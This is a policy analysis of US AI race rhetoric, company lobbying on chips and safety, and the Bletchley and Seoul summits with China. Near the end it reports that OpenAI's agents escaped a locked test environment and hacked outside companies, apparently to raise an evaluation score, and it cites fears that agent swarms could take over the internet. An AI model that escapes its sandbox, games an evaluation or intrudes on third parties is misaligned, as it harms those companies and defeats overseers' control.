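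The public evidence for a race was thin. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who later took a diplomatic post in the Trump administration, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only where it recommended that the United States build it, and offered no evidence that Beijing had an AGI program. China's best-known statement of intent, a State Council plan from 2017, set targets of world-leading AI by 2030 and an industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Those targets were ambitious, but a government could meet them without trying to build anything like AGI.

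The report also contained basic mistakes. It referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". The report's first proposal was a national crash program in AI, and these mistakes suggest that few AI specialists had checked the text, though they don't make the recommendation wrong.

A reasonable defense of the Commission is that it may have known more than it published. China may have changed its policy since 2017 without announcing it, and a government racing in secret would leave little for a public report to cite. The commissioners also received classified briefings, and their transmittal letter explained that some findings from those briefings could go into a classified annex. But voters can't evaluate a classified annex, and Americans have been misled about a rival's lead before. In the late 1950s, politicians warned of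 a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which turned out to have four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

Companies were soon announcing spending on the scale of a national program. By May 2025, Cruz counted more than $1 trillion in new AI projects that year, including Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure plan that Altman had announced alongside President Trump and the heads of Oracle and SoftBank. Because private investors were already paying for data centers, the case for a publicly funded crash program was weaker, and the government would have less say over what the companies built than it would have had as the customer.

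### The order and the plan

Race rhetoric predates Trump's return to office. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples from both parties. In June 2023, a month after the Judiciary hearing, Chuck Schumer called innovation the "north star" of AI policy and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI. He also warned that AI could create new threats "unless safeguards are in place". Schumer and Biden, like Cantwell, wanted the United States to win the race with safeguards.

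Trump still described AI as a race but dropped most of the talk of safeguards. On his first day back in office he rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI, whose requirements the White House called "onerous". On January 23, 2025 he signed a replacement intended to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It made Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, responsible for writing an action plan together with the national security adviser and David Sacks, the senior adviser on AI. Kratsios's office asked the public for ideas and received about 10,000 responses.

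The White House published the plan in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*. Kratsios explained it a week later at a Washington event, and the transcript is CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). He gave the overarching theme as "America has to win the AI race" and described three parts:

- Innovation, which meant research funding and a regulatory environment in which companies could develop AI without being "scared of state level laws".
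- Infrastructure, chiefly electricity and data centers.
- Exports, so that other countries would run on American chips, cloud services, models and applications.

Kratsios thought fear had driven almost all of the Biden administration's decisions on AI, and he criticized the earlier policy for setting "very weird, arbitrary limits" around testing models before release. This domestic message opposed a practice that the United States had promoted at the early summits. Because Kratsios was speaking to an American audience as the official in charge, statements like this one are the place to start in judging whether the Trump administration contradicted itself abroad.

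The export part came from Kratsios's experience during Trump's first term, when he traveled the world trying to persuade governments to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their telephone networks. He considered the Western equipment better, but he found the task difficult because the United States had no attractive package to offer as a replacement. With AI, he wanted the United States to reach foreign markets first. An accompanying order therefore directed American development finance agencies, which were used to lending for ports and aircraft, to give priority to AI exports.

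### Different finish lines

Officials who agreed that there was a race did not agree on what it was for.

| Speaker | What winning would mean | What the speaker wanted from regulators |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission, November 2024 | Acquiring AGI | Nothing specified |
| Cruz, May 2025 | Leading in innovation and adoption | A "regulatory sandbox" to remove barriers |
| Cantwell, May 2025 | Spreading open American systems around the world | Standards developed by NIST |
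| Kratsios, July 2025 | A world that runs on American technology | Rules under which companies can innovate with certainty |

These differences greatly affect the case for restraint. If the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, a delay of a few months for safety testing might lose everything. But no single month decides a competition for customers, who may well prefer a tested product. Smith told the Commerce Committee that the most important factor would be "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world", as Tech Policy Press reported. On that view, testing could help the United States win, which is close to what Gina Raimondo had argued in San Francisco.

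Speakers seldom distinguished the race to AGI from the race for customers. A senator could invoke the urgency of the first while discussing a bill that mattered mainly to the second. Foreign officials who hear that America must "win" therefore learn little about how much risk Washington would accept to win.

### Race rhetoric as an argument against rules

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, focuses more on how people use the idea of an AI race than on whether there is one. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting position that a country should give up safety rules now, build a lead, and deal with the risks later from a position of strength. He argues that once AI leadership becomes a matter of national survival, a policy question with several reasonable answers turns into a test of patriotism, in which lenient regulation always counts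 as the patriotic choice.

In May 2025, two weeks after Cruz's hearing, the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the moratorium warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China, but it did not become law.

Abiri holds that the position depends on three assumptions, all of them false.

Abiri first disputes the claim that a lead will last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed gains little time. Cruz could draw the opposite lesson from the same figures, since a small lead is easy to lose. Who is right depends on whether a country can turn a short lead into a lasting one. A few months might be enough if AI systems become able to do most AI research themselves, but Abiri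 is right if rivals keep catching up, as they have so far.

Abiri also disputes the second assumption, that rules slow innovation, partly by citing research on environmental regulation, including a review which found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies compete over months, so a slow test could hurt them more than a pollution limit hurts a factory. But Altman's 2023 testimony supports Abiri's argument. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, and the company was still ahead of its competitors when the model came out.

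Finally, the position assumes that winning without rules makes the country safer. Abiri expects cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AGI that its makers cannot control. In each case the danger comes partly from American systems, which adversaries can steal, copy or use. Being ahead of China does not protect anyone from a model that helps a terrorist. This is the most persuasive part of his argument, although it supports rules aimed at those dangers better than regulation in general. It has no bearing, for example, on Cruz's complaint about anti-discrimination testing.

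Abiri also suggests that the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. That is surely part of the explanation, and OpenAI and Google both cited national security to argue against state AI laws in 2025. But it can't be all of it, because Cruz scolded companies for supporting too much regulation, which is odd for someone merely repeating what the industry wants. He may well believe what he says about China, and his arguments could be just as effective at stopping a safety bill if he does.

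### How real the competition is

Like American officials, Chinese leaders talk about AI as a rivalry between countries, and Abiri quotes several of them. Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in 2018 that China should occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. At another session in April 2025, he urged officials to master advanced chips and foundational software. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' development. In *People's Daily*, the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers.

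Su had good grounds for telling senators that American leadership was "absolutely not guaranteed". The shrinking performance gap shows that Chinese companies were competing effectively. Huawei's success abroad shows that a Chinese supplier can win markets despite American opposition, and once a government has built its services on one country's technology, replacing it is slow and expensive.

China's record on regulation fits Cruz's account less well. In 2023 Beijing published draft rules for generative AI that would have required blanket licensing. It dropped that requirement from the final version in July, apparently to help its companies, but still required security assessments, algorithm filings and content that respected "core socialist values". Chinese developers then closed most of the gap with their American competitors under rules stricter in several respects than anything Congress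 had passed. In his April 2025 remarks, Xi also warned of the "unprecedented risks and challenges" of AI.

There is strong evidence that the United States and China are competing over chips, models and foreign customers. The evidence is much weaker that China was racing to build AGI when the Commission recommended that America do so, and weaker still that safety rules would have let China win.

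## What AI companies said about democratic AI and about safety

Sam Altman's Senate testimony was one part of a longer case that AI companies made to Washington. He published its best-known version in The Washington Post on July 25, 2024, fourteen months after he had asked senators for a licensing agency. He wanted "democratic AI" to defeat "authoritarian AI", according to Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. "There is no third option," wrote Altman, in *Who will control the future of AI?*

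The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* lists four requests from Altman: stronger security, more infrastructure, trade diplomacy for AI and new models for global norms. They no longer included a licensing agency. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for mandatory safety rules, replied the same day in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* that cybersecurity and export controls would not be enough.

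Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a fuller version that October in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay rivals' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hoped that even its adversaries would eventually find it better to accept that bargain than to compete.

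### Six premises

The argument from "somebody will lead in AI" to "the United States should build faster and keep chips from China" requires at least six premises, most of which are factual claims.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody will soon build very powerful AI, whatever the United States does | Forecast | American companies set much of the pace, so if they slowed down, others might too |
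| The country that leads will gain lasting power | Forecast | Rivals have so far caught up within months |
| Democracies would use that power better than autocracies | Mostly a value judgment | A company or an elected government could abuse it too |
| The United States leads but could fall behind | Fact | Little, since the gap between American and Chinese models has shrunk |
| Keeping chips from China slows it down | Fact | China may build its own chips sooner |
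| Going faster prevents more harm than it causes | Forecast and value judgment | Nobody has measured either side |

Amodei has himself questioned the third premise. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies me", then named AI companies as the next tier of risk because they control the data centers and can influence very large numbers of users. If companies hold that power, a model built in a democracy isn't necessarily under democratic control.

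The argument depends mostly on its last premise, which companies seldom state. In an invented example, going faster cuts the chance of a Chinese lead from 30 to 20 percent but raises the chance of losing control of an AI system from 5 to 10 percent. Going faster then makes sense only if a Chinese lead would be more than half as bad as losing control, and people can disagree about that even if they agree on every fact about China.

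The argument also ties keeping chips from China to building AI quickly, but the two policies can be separated. Keeping chips from China lengthens the American lead even if no American company speeds up, and the United States could use the extra time to test its models for longer. Amodei's coalition was meant to restrict chips and build quickly, but by September 2026 he was using the same chip controls to argue for going slower.

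### What the companies asked Washington for

OpenAI sent its requests to the White House on March 13, 2025, while officials were collecting ideas for the AI action plan. The company's chief global affairs officer wrote the submission and put a quotation from President Trump about America's "global dominance" at the top (Lehane, 2025). In a passage quoted in Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan*, OpenAI described the American industry as approaching AGI and the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030".

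Most of the requests would have made OpenAI's business easier. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company wanted relief from "overly burdensome state laws" and a partnership with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". OpenAI also argued that the United States risked losing its lead unless American models could keep learning from copyrighted material, a practice over which newspapers and authors were suing the company. In Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, Lehane compared the moment to 1944, when the United States built a global financial system on the dollar, and asked how the country could use its lead in AI "to win the world".

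Two months later OpenAI began a program called OpenAI for Countries, which offered to help governments build data centers and adapt ChatGPT to local needs, in coordination with the American government. OpenAI presented the program as a way to spread democratic AI. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, so in practice "democratic" described only the supplier.

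Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls. Chhabra (2025), its witness at a Senate hearing in December 2025, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chhabra thought even the Biden administration had moved too slowly. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued more broadly that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

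The Chinese company DeepSeek had seemed to weaken that case in early 2025, when it released a cheap and capable model. Amodei told Schneider in an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk that people who had only just started paying attention had misread the release, because costs had been falling across the industry for some time. If he was right, every company could do more with a given number of chips, and the country with more chips would still be ahead.

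Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, opposed the export controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent and that the controls had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Huang also talked about a race, but he meant a race over whose technology the world would use, which he thought America would win by selling its own. He and Amodei disagreed about China throughout 2026, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* on the day Huang was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee.

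All three companies told Washington how America could win the AI race, and each proposed government action that would help its own business. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China. OpenAI wanted data centers, training data and fewer state laws. Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers, so it loses little directly when Nvidia cannot sell to China. These interests don't make any of them wrong, but a senator who accepts that there is a race still has to choose between opposite policies on chip exports.

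In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners were in China or other restricted regions. Chhabra testified that no other leading AI company had done so. Turning away paying customers is better evidence that Anthropic believed its own position than testifying against another company's sales.

### The same speakers, over time and abroad

Altman's position on oversight moved a long way in three years, and then part of the way back.

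| Date | Audience | Position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | An agency that can grant and withdraw licenses |
| July 2024 | Readers of The Washington Post | An American-led coalition that sets global norms |
| March 2025 | The White House | A voluntary federal partnership and fewer state laws |
| May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | Regulation that "does not slow us down" |
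| July 2026 | Podcast listeners | "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" |
| September 2026 | The public, on X | "We need to pace the frontier" |

By 2025 Altman had withdrawn most of what he proposed in 2023, and each position suited its audience. In 2023 he recommended licensing AI to senators who were already proposing it, and in 2025 he offered a voluntary partnership to an administration that had just rescinded Biden's order on AI.

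Amodei's requests changed less. In July 2023 he recommended to a Senate subcommittee that the government secure the chip supply chain and set up a testing regime for powerful models, and at the San Francisco meeting in November 2024 he supported mandatory testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that by June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. He asked for this in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard.

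Amodei's view of speed did change. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely and supports chip controls, read Amodei's January 2026 essay as essentially a commitment to keep racing. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he also objected to its adversarial tone toward China. Eight months later Amodei was calling for a slowdown, though his view of China was much the same.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the company safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. OpenAI's later request for voluntary oversight doesn't contradict those commitments, because they were voluntary too. In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman told delegates that AI urgently needed safeguards and that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Four months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had told the White House that America's lead depended on "chips, data, talent and energy", and had praised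 efforts to get energy projects approved faster. The emphasis differed a good deal between the two audiences, though Altman had also suggested such an agency to American readers in his Washington Post article.

Amodei gave the Paris summit the same message he gave Washington, including the part that China would dislike. In a February 2025 statement, he called the summit a missed opportunity. He wanted democracies to lead in AI, and he wanted governments to pay much more attention to the chip supply chain and take AI's security risks more seriously.

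### From winning to pacing

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow AI development or halt it for a while. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) discussed this alongside a report from a day earlier, in which OpenAI said that democratic governments, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI.

OpenAI then revealed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, apparently to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the breach had affected him "viscerally" and had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

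A week later, staff at the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. A few days afterward, Willison (2026) put the count at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask anybody to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the statement in equally conditional terms, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

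Amodei dropped the condition on September 12, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI progress had been speeding up since roughly that summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also wrote that the OpenAI breach had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, equally willing to misbehave, could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

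His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

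In keeping with the old argument about China, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would pull ahead after that. If the lead were six months, American companies could together delay by six months. Chip controls therefore became a way to gain more time for safety. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) noted that Amodei repeated his request that Washington sell China neither advanced chips nor the equipment to make them. The plan is coherent, but it allows the least delay when the race is closest, which may be when people are most tempted to neglect safety.

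Rivals backed Dario Amodei within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details "need working through". Musk's support deserves less weight because he signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause while he was setting up his own AI company, xAI.

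On November 30, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline had five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. Under the speed limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, pointed out that the timing was good because Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

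### Conviction or commercial interest

David Sacks, President Trump's former senior adviser on AI, answered the September essay the same night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's use of regulation for its own benefit. Sacks would rather have courts hold companies liable for harmful products than have officials approve models, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

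In October Sacks made the charge more specific. He said Anthropic had written a bill, then circulating in Congress, that classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier system. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his objection that this would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The technical point is fair, because a fixed threshold catches more companies every year as computing gets cheaper, and large companies can afford compliance staff that startups can't. Raising the threshold over time would easily fix the problem.

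Critics on the left shared the suspicion but wanted more regulation. Timothy Noah thought Trump was foolish to reject rules altogether, and in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* he warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it down. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's newsletter of the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay that sale. Karpf also rejected Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors matter only when a government can punish the bank.

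Amodei's words partly support the critics. He promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A leading company gives up little by proposing a slowdown in which it keeps its lead. The politics also favored the proposal. Berkowitz wrote 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators were in a hurry to act, and thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

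Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, provides good evidence on the other side. In posts reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he said that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tended to play it down in the press. He had no reason to flatter the companies, since he also accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His account suggests that the leaders sincerely believe AI is dangerous and are racing anyway.

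Amodei also explained why he didn't call for a slowdown earlier. He argued that models in 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have learned little from extra time, whereas the models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can study. This account fits the facts reasonably well, since AI agents had started to break out of tests. But Anthropic also filed draft papers for its share sale in early June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, just as it began to talk about pausing. The timing alone therefore doesn't show whether the company was responding to the new evidence or to its financial interests.

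The companies' sacrifices are more informative than their statements. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which would be an expensive decision if safety was the real reason. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could embarrass it. Parekh reported that it also applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself, less than a quarter of the wait it wants the law to impose on everyone. One would expect that gap from a company that believes in slowing down but fears losing ground to rivals, though a company that wanted credit for a token gesture might also choose 14 days.

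On balance, Amodei's concern seems genuine. He began asking for compulsory testing in 2023, when Anthropic was far from leading the market, and kept asking after the Trump administration made such requests unwelcome. There is less reason to be confident about Altman, because his position had shifted with the political mood in Washington before. Either man could sincerely fear the danger and still want rules that suit his company, and neither has yet accepted a delay long enough for his company to lose the lead.

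Amodei's support for a full pause in AI development depends on China. He wrote in November that stopping development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), a week later he was willing to support a pause if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China. No company can arrange such a freeze, because it would require an agreement between Washington and Beijing and inspectors both trusted.

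## Bletchley and Seoul: what the Biden administration said and signed

The verified freeze on AI that Amodei described would go far beyond anything the United States and China agreed to under President Biden. Between November 2023 and November 2024, the two governments endorsed one summit declaration, two United Nations resolutions and a short position on AI and nuclear weapons. Over the same year, the Biden administration signed more detailed texts with its allies and told Americans it intended to stay ahead of China.

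### Bletchley: a shared worry and few promises

The governments at Bletchley focused on "frontier" AI, by which they mostly meant general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. They thought people might misuse these models and that the models might behave in ways their developers did not intend. Their declaration, published by the UK government, lists cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns and says the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed it.

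The promises were much weaker than the warning. The signatories resolved to:

- build a shared scientific understanding of the risks
- develop policies at home, including safety tests and more openness from companies
- support an international network of research on frontier safety
- keep talking, and meet again in 2024.

The Bletchley Declaration set a date only for the next meeting. It used "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" four times, allowed each country's approach to differ, and asked governments to consider the merits of "pro-innovation" regulation. It gave companies that build unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. A government could keep all of these promises and still let its companies build as fast as they liked, so an official who went home and talked about winning a race had not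 broken the declaration.

On the second day, a smaller group discussed safety testing with AI companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, along with firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but neither China nor any Chinese company. The same ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration six months later, so the group that left China out had already formed at Bletchley.

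### Harris in London

Vice President Kamala Harris set out the American position at the embassy in London on November 1, 2023, the day before she joined the summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she first discussed cyberattacks on a new scale and AI-designed bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives. She agreed that these threats were profound and demanded global action.

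Harris wanted "AI safety" to cover the full range of harms, from threats to humanity to threats to one person. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, is that not existential for him? She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

The wider definition makes it harder to judge whether the United States was sincere. An engineered pathogen and a bad insurance algorithm call for different remedies, and a government could do a great deal about the algorithm without restraining a frontier developer. But the administration had also made Harris's argument at home. It had already issued an "AI Bill of Rights", and on October 30 Biden had signed an executive order on AI that dealt with many of the same harms.

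Parts of the speech were concrete. Harris announced the American AI Safety Institute, which would write standards for testing models, and said that developers would have to give the government the results of their safety tests. This reporting requirement went further than anything in the declaration, though it did not require developers to stop their work. Harris also called AI companies' voluntary promises to the White House a first step and asked Congress for legislation. She warned that without strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, their communities and democracy.

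Harris did not mention China or a race. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) presented her announcements as a demonstration of "U.S. leadership on AI", and she hoped other countries would copy American policies. In London, leadership meant writing good rules before anyone else did, but a year later officials in Washington also used the word to mean having better AI than China.

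### Seoul: thresholds, and one Chinese company

The Seoul meeting in May 2024 produced three government texts and a separate set of company promises.

| Text | Who accepted it | Most definite promise | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Support AI safety institutes and cooperation among them | Not on the list |
| Statement of Intent on safety science | The same leaders | Work toward an international network for safety research | Not on the list |
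| Ministerial Statement | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU | Aim for proposals on severe risks before the Paris summit | Joined the discussions but is not on the list |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above a set threshold | One company, Zhipu AI |

In the declaration reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". They also promised to protect democratic values, a phrase that does not appear in the Bletchley text. Hosts who badly wanted Beijing's signature would probably have left it out. A text agreed among the smaller Bletchley group may never have been open to China, so its absence from the lists doesn't show that it refused to sign.

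The ministers were more specific about danger and described two kinds of severe risk: a model that gives terrorists or other non-state actors real help with chemical or biological weapons, and a model that escapes human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies on thresholds, the points at which such risks would become severe unless reduced. This came closer to restraint than anything else Biden's officials signed at the summits, but the ministers did not agree on what should happen when a model crossed a threshold.

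The companies promised to go further. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists 16 companies, nine of them American. All 16 agreed to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would find intolerable, and in the worst case to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise of restraint left the companies discretion, because each would set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

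Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, accepted the same terms as OpenAI and Google on the day that leaders adopted a declaration without China. China's state-run press reported Zhipu's signature. Yang (2024), in *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*, also mentioned doubts about the event. It drew fewer countries than Bletchley, and OpenAI's chief executive did not attend.

### Seven hours in Geneva

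On May 14, a week before the Seoul summit, American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI. Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November, in Woodside, California, that their experts should meet. About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, The Japan Times (2024) reported. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who co-led the American delegation, later testified for Anthropic in favor of tighter chip controls.

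The day before the Geneva talks with China, a senior US official told reporters that the aim was not technical collaboration and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" (Martina and Hunnicutt, in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*). That ruled out bargaining over export controls, which Beijing badly wanted to discuss.

Four people who attended the talks recalled in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese treated runaway AI as an academic worry and quickly turned to export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames a mismatch between the delegations, as the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted.

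The mismatch seems to have been less clear-cut than that. China also sent people from its science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), so it probably could have discussed the technology in more depth if it had wanted to.

Each government used its public summary to complain about the other. The Americans reported raising the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese Foreign Ministry reported taking a "stern stance" on American restrictions (translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). It also wanted the United Nations to lead on global AI governance. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, pointed out that UN leadership could sideline the United States.

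One possible deal was "chips for safety", in which Washington would relax export controls and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. Singer opposes that trade and writes that it was rejected in 2024. A government that cared only about its lead would have turned it down, but so might one that cared a great deal about safety, because a delivery of chips is easier to verify than a promise to be careful. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that inspectors can count missiles and warheads but would find it much harder to count algorithms or work out everything they can do.

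Sullivan concedes that Geneva produced no significant results, but he values it as a first meeting where both sides identified risks that needed more work. He also thinks Beijing tends to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". In 2026, a columnist in Jewish World Review described a two-year halt in official engagement on AI safety.

### The United Nations and the nuclear statement

The United States and China agreed more easily at the United Nations General Assembly. The United States led a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which passed by consensus before the Seoul summit, where leaders welcomed it. Later in 2024, China led a resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). General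 Assembly resolutions of this sort are not binding, so co-sponsoring them required little of either government, but it does show that neither felt obliged to oppose everything its rival proposed.

Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and agreed that people, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan writes that the agreement took more than a year to negotiate. The Chinese are wary of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere, so Beijing would visibly differ from Moscow if it agreed with Washington.

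The United States gave up much less by agreeing to the statement. American officials had already declared that only humans would make such decisions, and by May 2024 the State Department was pressing China and Russia to make the same declaration, Martina and Hunnicutt reported. The Lima statement counts as restraint, but Washington had already adopted the limit, so the statement is better evidence about China's intentions than about America's.

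In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He was more worried about two nuclear powers being unable to agree on "basically anything" in this area. He answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement.

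Four days later the safety institutes met in San Francisco. The leaders in Seoul had expressed only a "shared ambition" to develop a network, although Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described this as an agreement to launch one. To its credit, the Biden administration had followed through on that ambition six months later.

### What the White House told Americans

Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on October 24, 2024, between the Seoul summit and the Lima meeting. Its full title also includes the goals of safety, security and trustworthiness. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), an official similarly told reporters that the government wanted to "maintain our edge over rivals" and to build effective safeguards on its own use of AI.

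Two Washington think tanks emphasized different aspects of the memorandum, both accurately. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, took it as a sign that the administration was serious about the danger of losing "the global AI race". The R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as building on Bletchley, Seoul and the work at the United Nations.

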